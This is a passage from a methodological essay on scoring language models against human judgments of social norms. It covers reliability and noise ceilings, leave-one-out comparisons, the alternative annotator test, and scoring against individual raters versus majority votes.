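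Norm studies have the same problem when their items are too similar, and dividing the model's correlation by the ceiling solves only part of it. In the running example, dropping the clear cases lowers the model's correlation from 0.88 to 0.67 but the ceiling only from 0.98 to 0.93. The model therefore falls from 90% of the ceiling to 72%.

### One result, several percentages

Papers often report a model's score as a percentage of the "human ceiling" or "noise ceiling", but they calculate this ceiling in different ways.

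In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) show every step in calculating the highest score a model can reach on one dataset. 25 people rated how authentic AI-generated images looked, and the researchers trained image-recognition networks to predict the average ratings. When the raters were split at random into groups of 12 and 13, the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.50. The Spearman–Brown formula raises this to 0.67 for all 25 raters, and the square root of that gives a ceiling of 0.82.

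They also calculated a lower ceiling that allows for the networks' own inconsistency. They trained each type of network ten times from different random starting points and measured how well the ten sets of predictions agreed. With $\rho_{\text{human}}$ for the reliability of the average ratings and $\rho_{\text{model}}$ for the agreement between the ten versions, the formula is

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\rho_{\text{human}} \times \rho_{\text{model}}}$$

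The most accurate network by correlation scored 0.63, and its versions agreed at 0.90. That one score could appear in a paper as any of four percentages:

| Figure used as the ceiling | Value | Score of 0.63 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two half-groups | 0.50 | 126% |
| Reliability of the full group's average | 0.67 | 94% |
| Square root of that reliability | 0.82 | 77% |
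| Square root, also allowing for the model's inconsistency | 0.78 | 81% |

As the 126% shows, a model can easily exceed the half-group correlation, because the model is compared with the average of all 25 people, which is more stable than the average of 12 or 13 that each half-group is compared with. The half-group correlation measures how well one small group predicts another, so it does not limit the score a model can reach.

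Some researchers nevertheless use it as a limit. *Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models that accept images predict the emotions people report on seeing a picture. It used the correlation between half-groups as the ceiling, without applying the Spearman–Brown step or the square root. For how aroused people felt when seeing a set of AI-generated pictures, the half-groups correlated at 0.69. The best model overall, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.39, which the paper reports as 56% of the ceiling. Applying both steps raises the ceiling to 0.90 and lowers the model's share to 43%.

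For most of their other emotion scales, the choice of formula hardly matters. Averaged over all 18 scales for those pictures, the half-groups correlated at 0.93 and the model scored 0.84, which they report as 89%, while the full calculation gives about 86%. The formulas differ most when ratings are noisy, which is also when researchers most need the correction. Here the error made the model look better than it was, which strengthens the paper's conclusion that models are weak on arousal.

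Kolling and colleagues use the square root of the reliability of the mean as the upper bound. So do Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, although one sentence in their appendix calls the reliability itself the upper bound before they give the correct formula. Readers should therefore check how a bound was calculated rather than rely on its label.

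Whether to correct for the model's own noise depends on what the score is for. A researcher who wants to know what a model has learned can reasonably remove the randomness in its answers, just as averaging many answers would. But if a household robot queries a model once and acts on the answer, the model's inconsistency affects what the robot does, so a corrected score would overstate how well the model performs in that use.

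A model can also reach a high percentage of the ceiling and still make large errors. The system that Kolling and colleagues tested, an average of four language models' ratings, reached between 75% and 81% of the ceiling. Yet it rated isolated words a full point too low on a scale from 0 to 6, and this offset accounted for 42% of its squared error. The models' 80% on isolated words looks better when compared with an older set of human ratings of the same words, which reached only 84% because those ratings had noise of their own and came from people with slightly different instructions or habits.

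### The correction in the 90-society study

In the 90-society study, Eriksson and colleagues corrected for chance variation in both the survey averages and the language models' answers, but this did little to raise the models' weak correlations across societies.

For the survey, they split each society's respondents into two halves and used the same halves for every scenario. For each scenario, they correlated the two halves' averages across societies, applied the Spearman–Brown formula and took the square root. The result is the highest correlation with the survey averages that a model can be expected to reach, and it averaged 0.90 across scenarios. Since 0.90 squared is 0.81, about a fifth of the variation between societies in the survey averages is due to chance.

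For the models, they compared the average of the first two answers with the average of the third and fourth, and used the same formula to estimate the reliability of the five-answer average. They then divided each scenario's correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The third row below shows roughly what happens when only the survey's noise is removed, by dividing the average correlation by 0.90:

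| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation across societies | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Reliability of the model's own averages | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Corrected for survey noise only (approximate) | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Corrected for both kinds of noise | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

A model that predicted the true average of every society exactly would have scored about 0.90 before any correction, while the best of the four models scored 0.33. Even with both corrections, Gemini's score of 0.40 corresponds to only 16% of the variance between societies.

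The correction also changes the order of the models. GPT-5.4 starts below GPT-5 and ends marginally above it, mainly because its repeated answers were less consistent, so it gets a larger adjustment. Claude was very consistent and gains almost nothing from the adjustment for model noise. The rise from 0.24 to 0.33 therefore should not count as evidence that GPT-5.4 would serve a user better than Claude, unless the user plans to average a large number of answers.

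This kind of adjustment corrects only for random variation. If a survey reaches mostly students in one country and mostly office workers in another, both halves of each sample share the same bias. The halves will agree with each other, so reliability will be high and the bias won't show up in the ceiling. The check on university students in the same study partly addresses this problem.

### The ceiling for a difference

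Reliability matters even more when a researcher wants to know how people's judgments change between two conditions, such as a robot and a human doing the same thing. Let $\rho_R$ and $\rho_H$ be the reliabilities of the average ratings for robots and for humans, and let $r_{RH}$ be the correlation between the two sets of averages. If the two sets are equally spread out and come from separate groups of raters, the reliability of the difference is

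$$\rho_{\text{difference}} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(\rho_R+\rho_H) - r_{RH}}{1-r_{RH}}$$

Suppose both reliabilities are 0.95 and the two sets of averages correlate at 0.90. The reliability of the difference is then (0.95 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.90) = 0.50, and the ceiling is its square root, 0.71.

This happens because subtracting one set of averages from the other removes most of what they share, while their noise adds up. If each set has a variance of 1, of which 0.05 is noise, and the two sets correlate at 0.90, their difference has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.90 = 0.20. Noise makes up 0.10 of that, so the reliability of the difference is only 0.50. In the running example, it takes about 28 raters to reach a reliability of 0.95 and only one or two to reach 0.50. The contrast between two groups of 28 people can therefore be about as noisy as one person's ratings, even though each group's averages are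 highly reliable.

In the robot study, GPT-4's correlation for the difference between robots and humans was only 0.20. If the ceiling there were 0.71, GPT-4 would have reached 28% of it, so noise would still explain only a small part of the failure. The true ceiling was probably higher. The researchers deliberately chose behaviours that people judge differently in robots and humans, which should lower the correlation between the two sets of averages and leave more real difference to measure. If that correlation were 0.60 instead of 0.90, the ceiling would be 0.94.

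### Yes-or-no answers

When raters answer "appropriate" or "inappropriate", the simplest measure of reliability is how often two of them agree. That figure is misleading if one answer is much more common. Two raters who each call 90% of behaviours appropriate would agree on 82% of them even if they answered independently, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

Cohen's kappa, a measure for two raters, subtracts this chance agreement. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance,

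$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

If the two people actually agree on 88% of behaviours, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.33, which is much less impressive. Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job by comparing observed disagreement, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

It works for any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing. On an ordered scale, researchers can also give a disagreement between 4 and 5 less weight than one between 1 and 5.

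When labels are set by majority vote, the researcher can calculate the highest accuracy a model can reach from how much the population agrees. Kappa and alpha describe how well raters agree, but their square roots do not give this ceiling. Suppose 70% of the population considers a behaviour appropriate, and the label comes from three random people. The chance that at least two of them say "appropriate" is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.78. A model that always knew the majority view of the population would match only 78% of the labels for behaviours this divisive. If 95% of people agreed, it would match 99%. An accuracy of 80% on a benchmark with three annotators per item could be close to the ceiling or far below it, depending on how controversial the items are.

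### Disagreement that is not a mistake

The reliability formula has a single term for everything that makes a person differ from the average. That term includes both careless clicks and firm convictions, such as the belief that a robot should never read private messages aloud. Calling the whole term "noise" seems to dismiss those convictions as measurement error. It may also excuse a model's mediocre correlation, because deep disagreement among people about a set of behaviours lowers the highest score a model can reach.

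In Wan and colleagues' study of physical descriptions, 304 American participants rated how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has a given feature, such as a chiselled jawline. Agreement was highest for women and lowest for non-binary people. The researchers note that the low agreement may reflect a real variety of ideas about non-binary people, because there is less of a shared cultural image of them. If so, asking the raters to take more care would not have made them agree.

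The ceiling applies only to predicting the average. A model that gives one number per item cannot account for who happened to be sampled, and the calculation is the same whether people deviate from the average out of carelessness or principle. It does not imply that the minority is wrong or that the average is the right target.

This reply is correct, but it means that reaching 100% of the ceiling is a much weaker achievement than it sounds, because a model could do so without any information about who disagrees, how strongly or why.

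Lasting disagreement also becomes predictable once the target is a particular group of people. Suppose that, of the 0.96 variance in the running example, 0.72 comes from lasting personal views and 0.24 from momentary slips, and that a robot serves a household of three. A model that knows only the general public's averages has a ceiling of 0.82 against the household's average ratings. A model that also knew the three residents' lasting views would have a ceiling of

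$$\sqrt{\frac{0.64+0.72/3}{0.64+0.96/3}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.88}{0.96}} \approx 0.96$$

A developer who took 0.82 as the highest score a model can reach would stop improving the model too early. To find out how much of the disagreement between raters is lasting, the developer would have to ask the same people about the same behaviours twice, some weeks apart, because with only one round of ratings the developer can't tell a settled view from a passing mood.

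## Comparing the model with one left-out person

A score of 90% of the reliability ceiling compares the model with a perfect predictor, and no human rater predicts perfectly. Many readers would rather know whether the model does better than an ordinary person. We can check this with leave-one-out agreement, which scores one of the raters on the same test as the model.

### What one person scores

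After scoring one person against the average of everyone else, the researcher puts that person back, removes the next one, and continues until everyone has been scored. The average of these scores is the score of a typical person.

Its expected value follows from the two parts of a rating. The left-out person's rating of item $i$ is the true average $t_i$ plus a personal deviation. The average of the other $k-1$ people is $t_i$ plus their leftover noise. Only $t_i$ appears in both, so their covariance is $\sigma_t^2$, and dividing by the two standard deviations gives

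$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}\;\sqrt{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2/(k-1)}} = \sqrt{\rho_1\,\rho_{k-1}}$$

Leave-one-out agreement is therefore the square root of the product of two reliabilities, that of a single rater and that of the other raters' mean. In the running example, single-rater reliability is 0.40 and the mean of the other 39 people has a reliability of 0.963, so a typical person should score √(0.40 × 0.963) = 0.62. The model scores 0.88, and a perfect predictor would score 0.98.

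*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) provides data for checking the formula. It used an archive of 140 English speeches scored by about 80 trained raters. For fluency, single-rater reliability was 0.371 and the reliability of the mean was 0.979, so the formula predicts an agreement of 0.60 between one rater and the consensus. The measured agreement was 0.62.

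### A bar, not a ceiling

Uehara, like some other researchers, calls this figure a human "ceiling", but his own scoring system exceeded it, reaching 0.818 on the same speeches. About 19% of the individual raters scored higher than the system. The highest score a perfect predictor could expect was 0.99, the square root of 0.979. Both people and models can score above the leave-one-out figure, so it is misleading to call a model "superhuman" for exceeding it slightly.

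How high the bar stands depends on how much people agree. A model's expected correlation with the others' average is its correlation with the true averages multiplied by $\sqrt{\rho_{k-1}}$. The person's score contains the same factor, so it cancels, and the model beats a typical person exactly when

$$\text{correlation with the true averages} > \sqrt{\rho_1}$$

In the running example, that threshold is √0.40 = 0.63, so a model could get a great deal wrong and still pass. If single-rater reliability were 0.85, the threshold would be 0.92, and the same model, which scores 0.90, would fail.

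The number of raters changes both scores but not which is higher:

| People in the study | Typical person against the others | Model against the same others |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| 40 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Unlimited | 0.63 | 0.90 |

Leaving a person's own rating in the average inflates that person's score, because the rating is then compared partly with itself. With 40 raters, the typical score rises only from 0.62 to 0.64. With three, it rises from 0.48 to 0.77, which would make the model appear to score lower than the typical person when it actually scores higher.

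On absolute error, the running example comes out the other way. A typical person's rating is 0.79 points from the average of the other 39, while the model, with its offset of one point, has an error of 1.00:

| | Correlation with the human average | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Typical person | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Model, one point too high | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Model, offset removed | 0.88 | 0.31 |
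| Same rating for everything, equal to the overall human average | undefined | 0.65 |
| Perfect predictor | 0.98 | 0.12 |

So the same model is much better than a person at ordering the behaviours but worse at placing them on the scale.

In the fourth row, a program that gives every behaviour the same rating has a lower absolute error than the typical person (0.65 against 0.79). It beats nearly all of the 40 imaginary people, because they are equally noisy and their errors over 100 behaviours therefore lie close together, mostly between 0.67 and 0.91. This happens whenever single-rater reliability is below about 0.5, because people's ratings of the same behaviour then vary more than the average ratings of different behaviours. Anyone who reports that a model "beats most humans" on absolute error should therefore report a correlation too.

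The example also shows that the percentage of people the model beats is a poor measure of how large its lead is. When raters are about equally noisy, a small drop in the model's error can take the model from beating almost none of them to beating almost all of them.

### Four models against 555 Americans

The best-known comparison of this kind for social norms is by Strimling and colleagues. They used a January 2023 survey in which 555 people in the United States, recruited for a balance of gender, age, politics and education, rated everyday behaviour from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The survey combined 37 behaviours, such as belching, flirting and taking a selfie, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview. This gave 555 scenarios, which matches the number of participants only by coincidence. Each participant rated 10 behaviours in five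 situations, or 50 scenarios. The paper reports about 40 ratings per scenario, although these figures imply an average of 50.

The researchers asked GPT-4.5 to imagine that a number of Americans had rated a scenario and to estimate their average rating, to two decimal places if it could. They asked five times per scenario and averaged the answers. They calculated the mean absolute error of the model and of every participant relative to the group average. A few months later, in August 2025, they repeated the study with three newer models. All four models are now outdated, but the method is still in use.

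People could answer only in whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the models' estimates:

| | Participants beaten, with decimals | Participants beaten, in whole numbers | Error with decimals | Error in whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5% | 98.7% | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 0.87 | 0.95 |

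GPT-4.5 had a smaller error than any of the 555 people, and in whole numbers it still did better than 553 of them. Only about 22 people did better than Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the four models here.

GPT-4.5's lead over a typical person was probably large. The median standard error of the human averages was 0.32 points, which with 40 ratings per scenario implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about two points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a typical person would have been about 1.6 points from the average, more than twice as far as GPT-4.5.

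GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variance in the human averages, and the other three models' estimates explained between 82% and 91%. The models could not have done this without distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, so they did not win in the way the constant program did.

Which model did best depends on the measure. GPT-5 explained more of the variance than GPT-4.5 (91% against 89%), but its error was larger (0.81 points against 0.68). Strimling and colleagues suggest that understanding how norms relate to one another and placing them correctly on a scale are separate abilities, which may rest on different computations. That may be so, but the result doesn't require it, because a model that ranked scenarios slightly better and used the scale slightly worse, with ratings at the wrong level or spread, would produce the same figures.

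### Was the contest fair?

Häggström described the contest as "rigged in favor of humans", since the right answers are by definition what humans would typically say. This is partly right, but the right answer to each scenario was an average, and only the models were asked for one. Several features of the design favored one side or the other, and the advantages they gave differ greatly in size.

The participants may have had a small advantage from being included in the average they were compared with. Strimling and colleagues describe each person's error as a distance from the group average and do not mention removing that person's own rating. If it stayed in, each person's error was $(k-1)/k$ times their distance from the average of the others, where $k$ is the number of raters. With 40 raters, this makes the error 2.5% smaller. Removing each person's own rating would widen the models' lead,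 so the advantage cannot explain why the models did better. In their later study of 90 societies, Eriksson and colleagues compared each respondent with the average of the others.

The models had an advantage because they could answer in decimals. A person who knew every average exactly but had to answer in whole numbers would still be off by about 0.25 points on average. Rounding the models' answers removes this advantage and makes their results only slightly worse.

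Each model's answer was also an average over five calls, whereas each person answered once. Averaging helps only if the errors differ from call to call. According to the follow-up study, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), a model makes similar errors every time, so averaging probably helped little. A stricter comparison would use one randomly chosen model answer per scenario.

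Another possible problem is that participants rated different sets of 50 scenarios, and some sets may have been harder than others. The researchers recalculated each model's error on exactly the scenarios each person had rated and got nearly the same results.

A more serious objection is that people and models answered different questions.

### One's own view and an estimate of other people's

Participants rated how appropriate they found a behaviour, while the models estimated the participants' average rating. A participant who thinks kissing in a cinema is fine should rate it highly, even if she knows that most people mind it. The scoring then counts her honest answer as an error because it differs from the average.

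Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that each rating is mainly a person's report on a shared norm, so the model and the person are estimating the same standard. They cite research on how people rely on the perceived consensus of their culture, and studies of pluralistic ignorance, as evidence that people constantly try to work out what others think.

In pluralistic ignorance, many members of a group privately reject a norm but wrongly believe that the others accept it. This is awkward support for the defence, because it can arise only when private views differ from perceived norms. A survey question about appropriateness might elicit either, and participants might interpret it differently.

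The running example shows how much could depend on this. Of the variance of 0.96 in how individuals deviate from the true averages, suppose again that 0.72 reflects lasting personal views and 0.24 momentary slips. If people who were asked to estimate the average could set their own views aside completely, only the slips would remain, and a typical person's score would rise from 0.62 to

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.64}{0.64+0.24}\times 0.963} \approx 0.84$$

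The error would fall from 0.79 to 0.41 points, and the model would still lead on correlation, but only narrowly (0.88 to 0.84). But if people assume that everyone thinks as they do, changing the question will have no effect, and the human correlation that the model has to beat will stay at 0.62.

The follow-up study tested this directly with the same 555 scenarios and six language models by asking 320 participants to estimate the averages themselves. The models' estimates were still much better than the average person's, partly because people often chose the extremes of the scale, rating a behaviour as simply right or wrong, even when asked what the population would say on average.

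This is good evidence that the mismatch in tasks did not create the models' lead. It supports a narrower claim than the first study's headline result, though, because it shows the models beating the average person rather than 96% or more of people. Since people tended towards extreme answers, some of their disadvantage may come from unfamiliarity with estimating averages rather than ignorance of norms. If the true average is 6, someone who knows that most people approve and answers 9 is three points off. Such answers produce large absolute errors, although they may put the scenarios in roughly the right order.

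The models, by contrast, are unusually well placed for this task. They have learned from text by a vast number of people, and *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* discusses the idea that they aggregate human opinion. Few people have had to estimate numerically what the average American thinks of a behavior such as mumbling at the cinema.

Strimling and colleagues warned that their result might not extend to other cultures, and the 90-society study supports that caution. In that study, the models beat 46% to 82% of respondents on average, depending on the model. The two studies used different models, scales and samples, so the gap may not be due to culture alone.

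### The errors that models share

A model can be more accurate than almost every individual and still make more troublesome mistakes, because other models make them too. Among the 555 scenarios, the other models often shared GPT-4.5's worst errors. All four models rated mumbling at the cinema 2.1 to 3.0 points less acceptable than people did, and kissing there 1.5 to 3.0 points more acceptable. Three of the four badly underrated reading in church. Strimling and colleagues suggest that those models interpreted this as being absorbed in a book during the service, whereas the participants thought of hymns and scripture.

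In the ten scenarios where GPT-4.5 erred most, 24 of the other three models' 30 errors were in the same direction as GPT-4.5's. But GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room 4.7 points too low, while the other three rated it at most 1.1 points too high.

Across all 555 scenarios, the correlations between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, with an average of 0.49. Part of this is an artefact of the researchers measuring every model against the same sample of people. If chance made a human average too high, all the models appeared too low on that scenario. Given a standard error of about 0.32 points and the size of the models' errors, this should produce a correlation of only 0.1 or a little more, so most of the correlation comes from errors the models actually share.

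It limits what a second opinion from another model is worth. If four models have errors of equal size that correlate at $c$, averaging their estimates multiplies the typical error by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+3c}{4}}$$

With $c = 0.49$, the error falls by about 21%. If the errors were unrelated, it would fall by half. The follow-up study found the same pattern with its six models, whose combined estimates were little better than their separate ones. People's errors were larger but less alike, so combining their estimates gave much better results. Groups that combined people and models did best, because people and models make different mistakes.

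Leave-one-out agreement does not reflect how many people an error affects. A person who misjudges when it is acceptable to read in church affects the few people nearby, whereas a model repeats the same mistake in every home and office where people use it. A competing model may well make that mistake too.

### A formal test for replacing a person

Reporting that a model beats some percentage of people leaves open whether the result could be luck and how large a percentage is enough. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned leave-one-out comparison into a statistical test with a yes-or-no outcome. They designed it for researchers who want to label data with a language model instead of human annotators.

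The researcher leaves out one person and compares the model with that person on each item. For yes-or-no answers, each one's score is the share of the remaining people who gave the same answer. For ratings, the score depends on the distance from the remaining people's ratings, so whichever of the two is closer to their average scores better. The better score wins the item, and a tie counts as a win for both.

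Let $\rho^f$ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and $\rho^h$ the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. (These are not reliabilities, despite the letter.) The model beats this person if the data are strong enough to conclude that

$$\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ accounts for a model being cheaper and faster than a person. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters, and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs the most.

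The researcher repeats the test for every rater and corrects for the greater chance of a lucky result when running several tests. The winning rate is the share of raters whom the model beats, and the model passes if this rate is at least 0.5. The procedure needs at least three raters, and Calderon and colleagues found that 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

The margin can decide the outcome. Suppose that, out of 100 behaviours, the model agrees with more of the remaining raters than the left-out person does on 30, the person does better on 35, and they tie on 35. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.65 and $\rho^h$ is 0.70, so the model is slightly behind, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.08. If the researcher describes the raters as crowd workers, the margin is 0.1 and the evidence is too weak for the model to win. If the researcher describes them as experts, the margin is 0.2 and the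 model wins on the same answers, with a p-value of about 0.03 before the correction for testing several people.

Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity. They applied the test to ten datasets, none about everyday norms, using models that are long outdated, such as GPT-4o. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. But when they varied the margin for four of the models, all four failed on almost every dataset with a margin below 0.05, and nearly all passed on nearly every dataset with a margin above 0.3. A pass therefore means that the model is good enough given how much cheaper it is. Anyone claiming that a model is better than people should set the margin to zero, as Calderon and colleagues recommend.

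In the running example, the original model is closer than the left-out person to the others' average on only about 35% of behaviours, because of its one-point offset. It would fail the test with any of the recommended margins. With the offset removed, the share rises to 76% and the model would beat practically everyone. For researchers who care only about order, Calderon and colleagues suggest replacing all the ratings with ranks before running the test, which would also remove the offset.

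Ties create another weakness. In one of their datasets, where experts rated the factual consistency of summaries, 89% of the ratings were the highest possible. A model that gave every summary the top rating would pass, since it would tie with the experts on most items. Similarly, if most behaviours in a norm study are plainly acceptable, a model could pass by calling everything appropriate. As a remedy, Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rarer labels.

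They also prove that, for ratings, no left-out person can beat the average of all the raters, including that person. The average has the smallest possible total squared distance from everyone's ratings. Leaving a person out subtracts their squared distance from the average's total but nothing from their own total, since their distance from themselves is zero, so their total still can't be smaller than the average's. For categories, the majority answer is unbeatable for a similar reason. This explains much of what happened in the American study, because the comparison rewards the most typical answer, and people who report their own views are not trying to be typical.

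### Replacing one answer at a time

The alternative annotator test works best when a few people all judge the same items. It fits poorly with surveys in which hundreds of people each rate a small random selection. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes all three creators of the original test, offers a version for such data. For each item, the researcher draws three human answers at random, replaces one with the model's answer, and compares how well the three agree before and after, using a measure such as Krippendorff's alpha. Repeating this over many random samples of items shows how much the result depends on chance. By default, the model passes if the evidence shows that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%.

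In the running example, three people's ratings have an alpha of 0.40, with disagreement measured by squared distance. The allowed loss is 10% of the remaining 0.60, or 0.06. Replacing one person with the original model lowers alpha by 0.08, to 0.32, so the model fails. With its offset removed, the model raises alpha to 0.47.

Omar and colleagues ran the test with 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and choosing the best prompt for each raised this to 95. The dataset closest to social norms was Scruples, which contains ethical judgments of real-life anecdotes. Human agreement on Scruples was 0.38. It rose to 0.45 when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one of the people and fell to 0.08 when the small open model Llama-3.2-3B did.

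One image dataset had known correct labels, so the test's verdicts could be checked against them. Eight of the nine model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as a typical human passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Norms have no such answer key, so this check supports the test's statistics more than its use on questions of appropriateness.

When people agree only weakly with each other, a model can pass more easily and a pass is less informative, as with the leave-one-out bar. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once agreement among the people fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. They also simulated two groups of raters with different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did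 when the larger group dominated.

They propose that researchers who want to preserve such differences either run the test separately within each group or use a stricter version, in which a model also fails if it makes the answers agree too much. The corrected model in the running example would narrowly fail the stricter version because it raises agreement by 0.07, more than the 0.06 margin.

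## Scoring against one rater at a time and against panels

In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) advise researchers to score the model against each rater separately and then average the scores. They argue that it is usually a mistake to combine the raters' answers before scoring, using an average or a majority vote to remove individual quirks.

### What a majority vote does to the score

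Their simplest example uses yes-or-no answers. Suppose 60% of people consider each behaviour appropriate, and a model always says "appropriate". If the researcher compares it with one random person per behaviour, it agrees 60% of the time, which is how often it would agree with the people it serves. But if the researcher compares it with the majority vote of three random people, the expected agreement is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, because a vote comes out as "appropriate" more often than one person says it. The score keeps rising as the panel grows:

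| People in the majority vote | 1 | 3 | 5 | 25 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's agreement with the vote | 60% | 65% | 68% | 85% | 98% |

As the panel grows, the model's agreement with the majority approaches 100%, even though four in ten people disagree with the model about each behaviour. In the low-battery scene, a model that sends the robot to its dock scores 100% against the majority but agrees with only 82% of people.

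A majority vote can also rank two models in the wrong order. An example from Resnick and colleagues can be adapted to robots. Suppose that, of 100 robot behaviours, 35 each seem appropriate to 90% of people and the other 65 each seem appropriate to 30%. One model calls everything appropriate and another calls everything inappropriate. The lenient model agrees with a random person 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.3 = 51% of the time, and the strict one 49%. Against majority votes of three people, the lenient model scores 48% and the strict one 52%. With very large panels, the scores are 35% and 65%.

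The order changes because a vote counts a 70–30 split the same as a 90–10 split. The strict model gets full credit for 65 behaviours on which three in ten people disagree with it. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* shows the same loss of information with two items that have the same winning label, although raters lean more clearly towards "toxic" on one of them.

A single score against winning labels also mixes clear items with borderline ones. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), which is not about norms, five people labelled each turn of a conversation and a language model judged the same turns. The model's yes-or-no judgments matched the winning label 93% of the time when all five people agreed, but about 76% of the time when no label had more than two votes. Scoring against individuals takes into account how divided the raters were,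 because a model that contradicts a unanimous group agrees with nobody, while one that takes the losing side of a 3–2 split still agrees with two people out of five.

### Is there a right answer, and are all errors equally bad?

Whether to combine the raters' answers depends on two properties of the task, which Resnick and colleagues call "objectivity" and "equanimity". A task has objectivity if each item has a correct answer regardless of what the raters say. Detecting a tumour meets this condition, but judging whether a joke is funny does not, because the answer can differ from person to person. A task has equanimity if an error is equally bad on clear and borderline items. Missing a tumour does the patient the same harm however hard it was to see, but a hospital may face more liability for missing one that 90% of radiologists would have caught.

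When there is no correct answer, Resnick and colleagues measure a model's usefulness by its expected agreement with a randomly chosen person. They call this the subjective utility model and prove that scoring against one random rater per item gives an unbiased estimate of it. Extra raters make the estimate more precise, as long as the researcher averages the model's scores against each rater rather than the raters' answers. Resnick and colleagues recommend the same method when a correct answer exists but errors on clear items are worse than errors on unclear ones.

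The objective utility model applies when a correct answer exists and all errors are equally bad, so only matching that answer counts. Researchers should then find the correct answers for at least some items, for example from biopsies. Human answers can be a poor substitute. In an example from Resnick and colleagues, a classifier is right 99% of the time, while individual raters misjudge 20% of positive items and 30% of negative ones. The classifier would agree with a single rater only 74% of the time, and with the majority of five raters 88% of the time.

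Bigger panels help in that example, but not always. Resnick and colleagues also construct a case in which scoring against a single rater ranks two classifiers correctly and scoring against a panel of three reverses the order, although the differences are a fraction of a percentage point.

Knowing the raters' error rate does not solve the problem either. If human labels are right 90% of the time, a perfect classifier scores 90% against them. A classifier that is right only 80% of the time can score the same if it repeats all of the raters' mistakes. Language models learn from human writing, so they may well share some human mistakes.

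### Which case social norms fall under

Resnick and colleagues discuss an online community's rules, which are close to social norms. Suppose 90% of members think one post breaks the rules and 60% think another does. The first post is the worse violation if breaking the rules is a matter of degree, but if it is a matter of fact, both posts may break the rules, with more members agreeing about the first because it is easier to recognise.

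Norms can be read in the same two ways. Strimling and colleagues treat a norm as a shared fact that each person reports with some error. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for scoring AI systems in general, similarly assumes that each item has a hidden correct label. The method estimates from the data how strict, lenient or erratic each rater is and weights the answers accordingly. An item on which the raters remain divided earns partial credit.

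They then checked how much the ranking of AI systems changed when they used only some of the raters. On a dataset where the raters were unanimous about 17% of items, their method gave more stable rankings than majority voting. On a dataset with 78% unanimity, the two methods ranked the systems identically, though there were only two systems.

This approach is risky for norms. A person who sincerely objects to most of what a household robot does will look like an overly strict rater, and the method will discount their objections. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that such methods could obscure genuine minority views. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, points out that the decision to pool answers is partly a decision about values, because pooling can erase minority views.

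For most uses, disagreement among raters is better read as a spread of attitudes than as error about a shared fact. No independent test can confirm a norm the way a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis. Shouting in a library is inappropriate largely because people disapprove of it, and it is hard to see what evidence could show that nearly everyone in a society was mistaken about its own norm. Even someone who thinks norms are shared facts should usually score against individuals, because some errors about norms are worse than others. A robot that reads a private message aloud will upset almost everyone present, while one that vacuums during a film may bother only some of the family.

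The average is the right standard, however, when a researcher wants to know whether a model can identify the prevailing view. If the question is what Americans on average think of kissing in a cinema, the correct answer is the population average, and a large survey can estimate it closely. Strimling and colleagues asked a question of this kind, so their use of the average was justified, but their result does not show how often a model would agree with a randomly chosen person.

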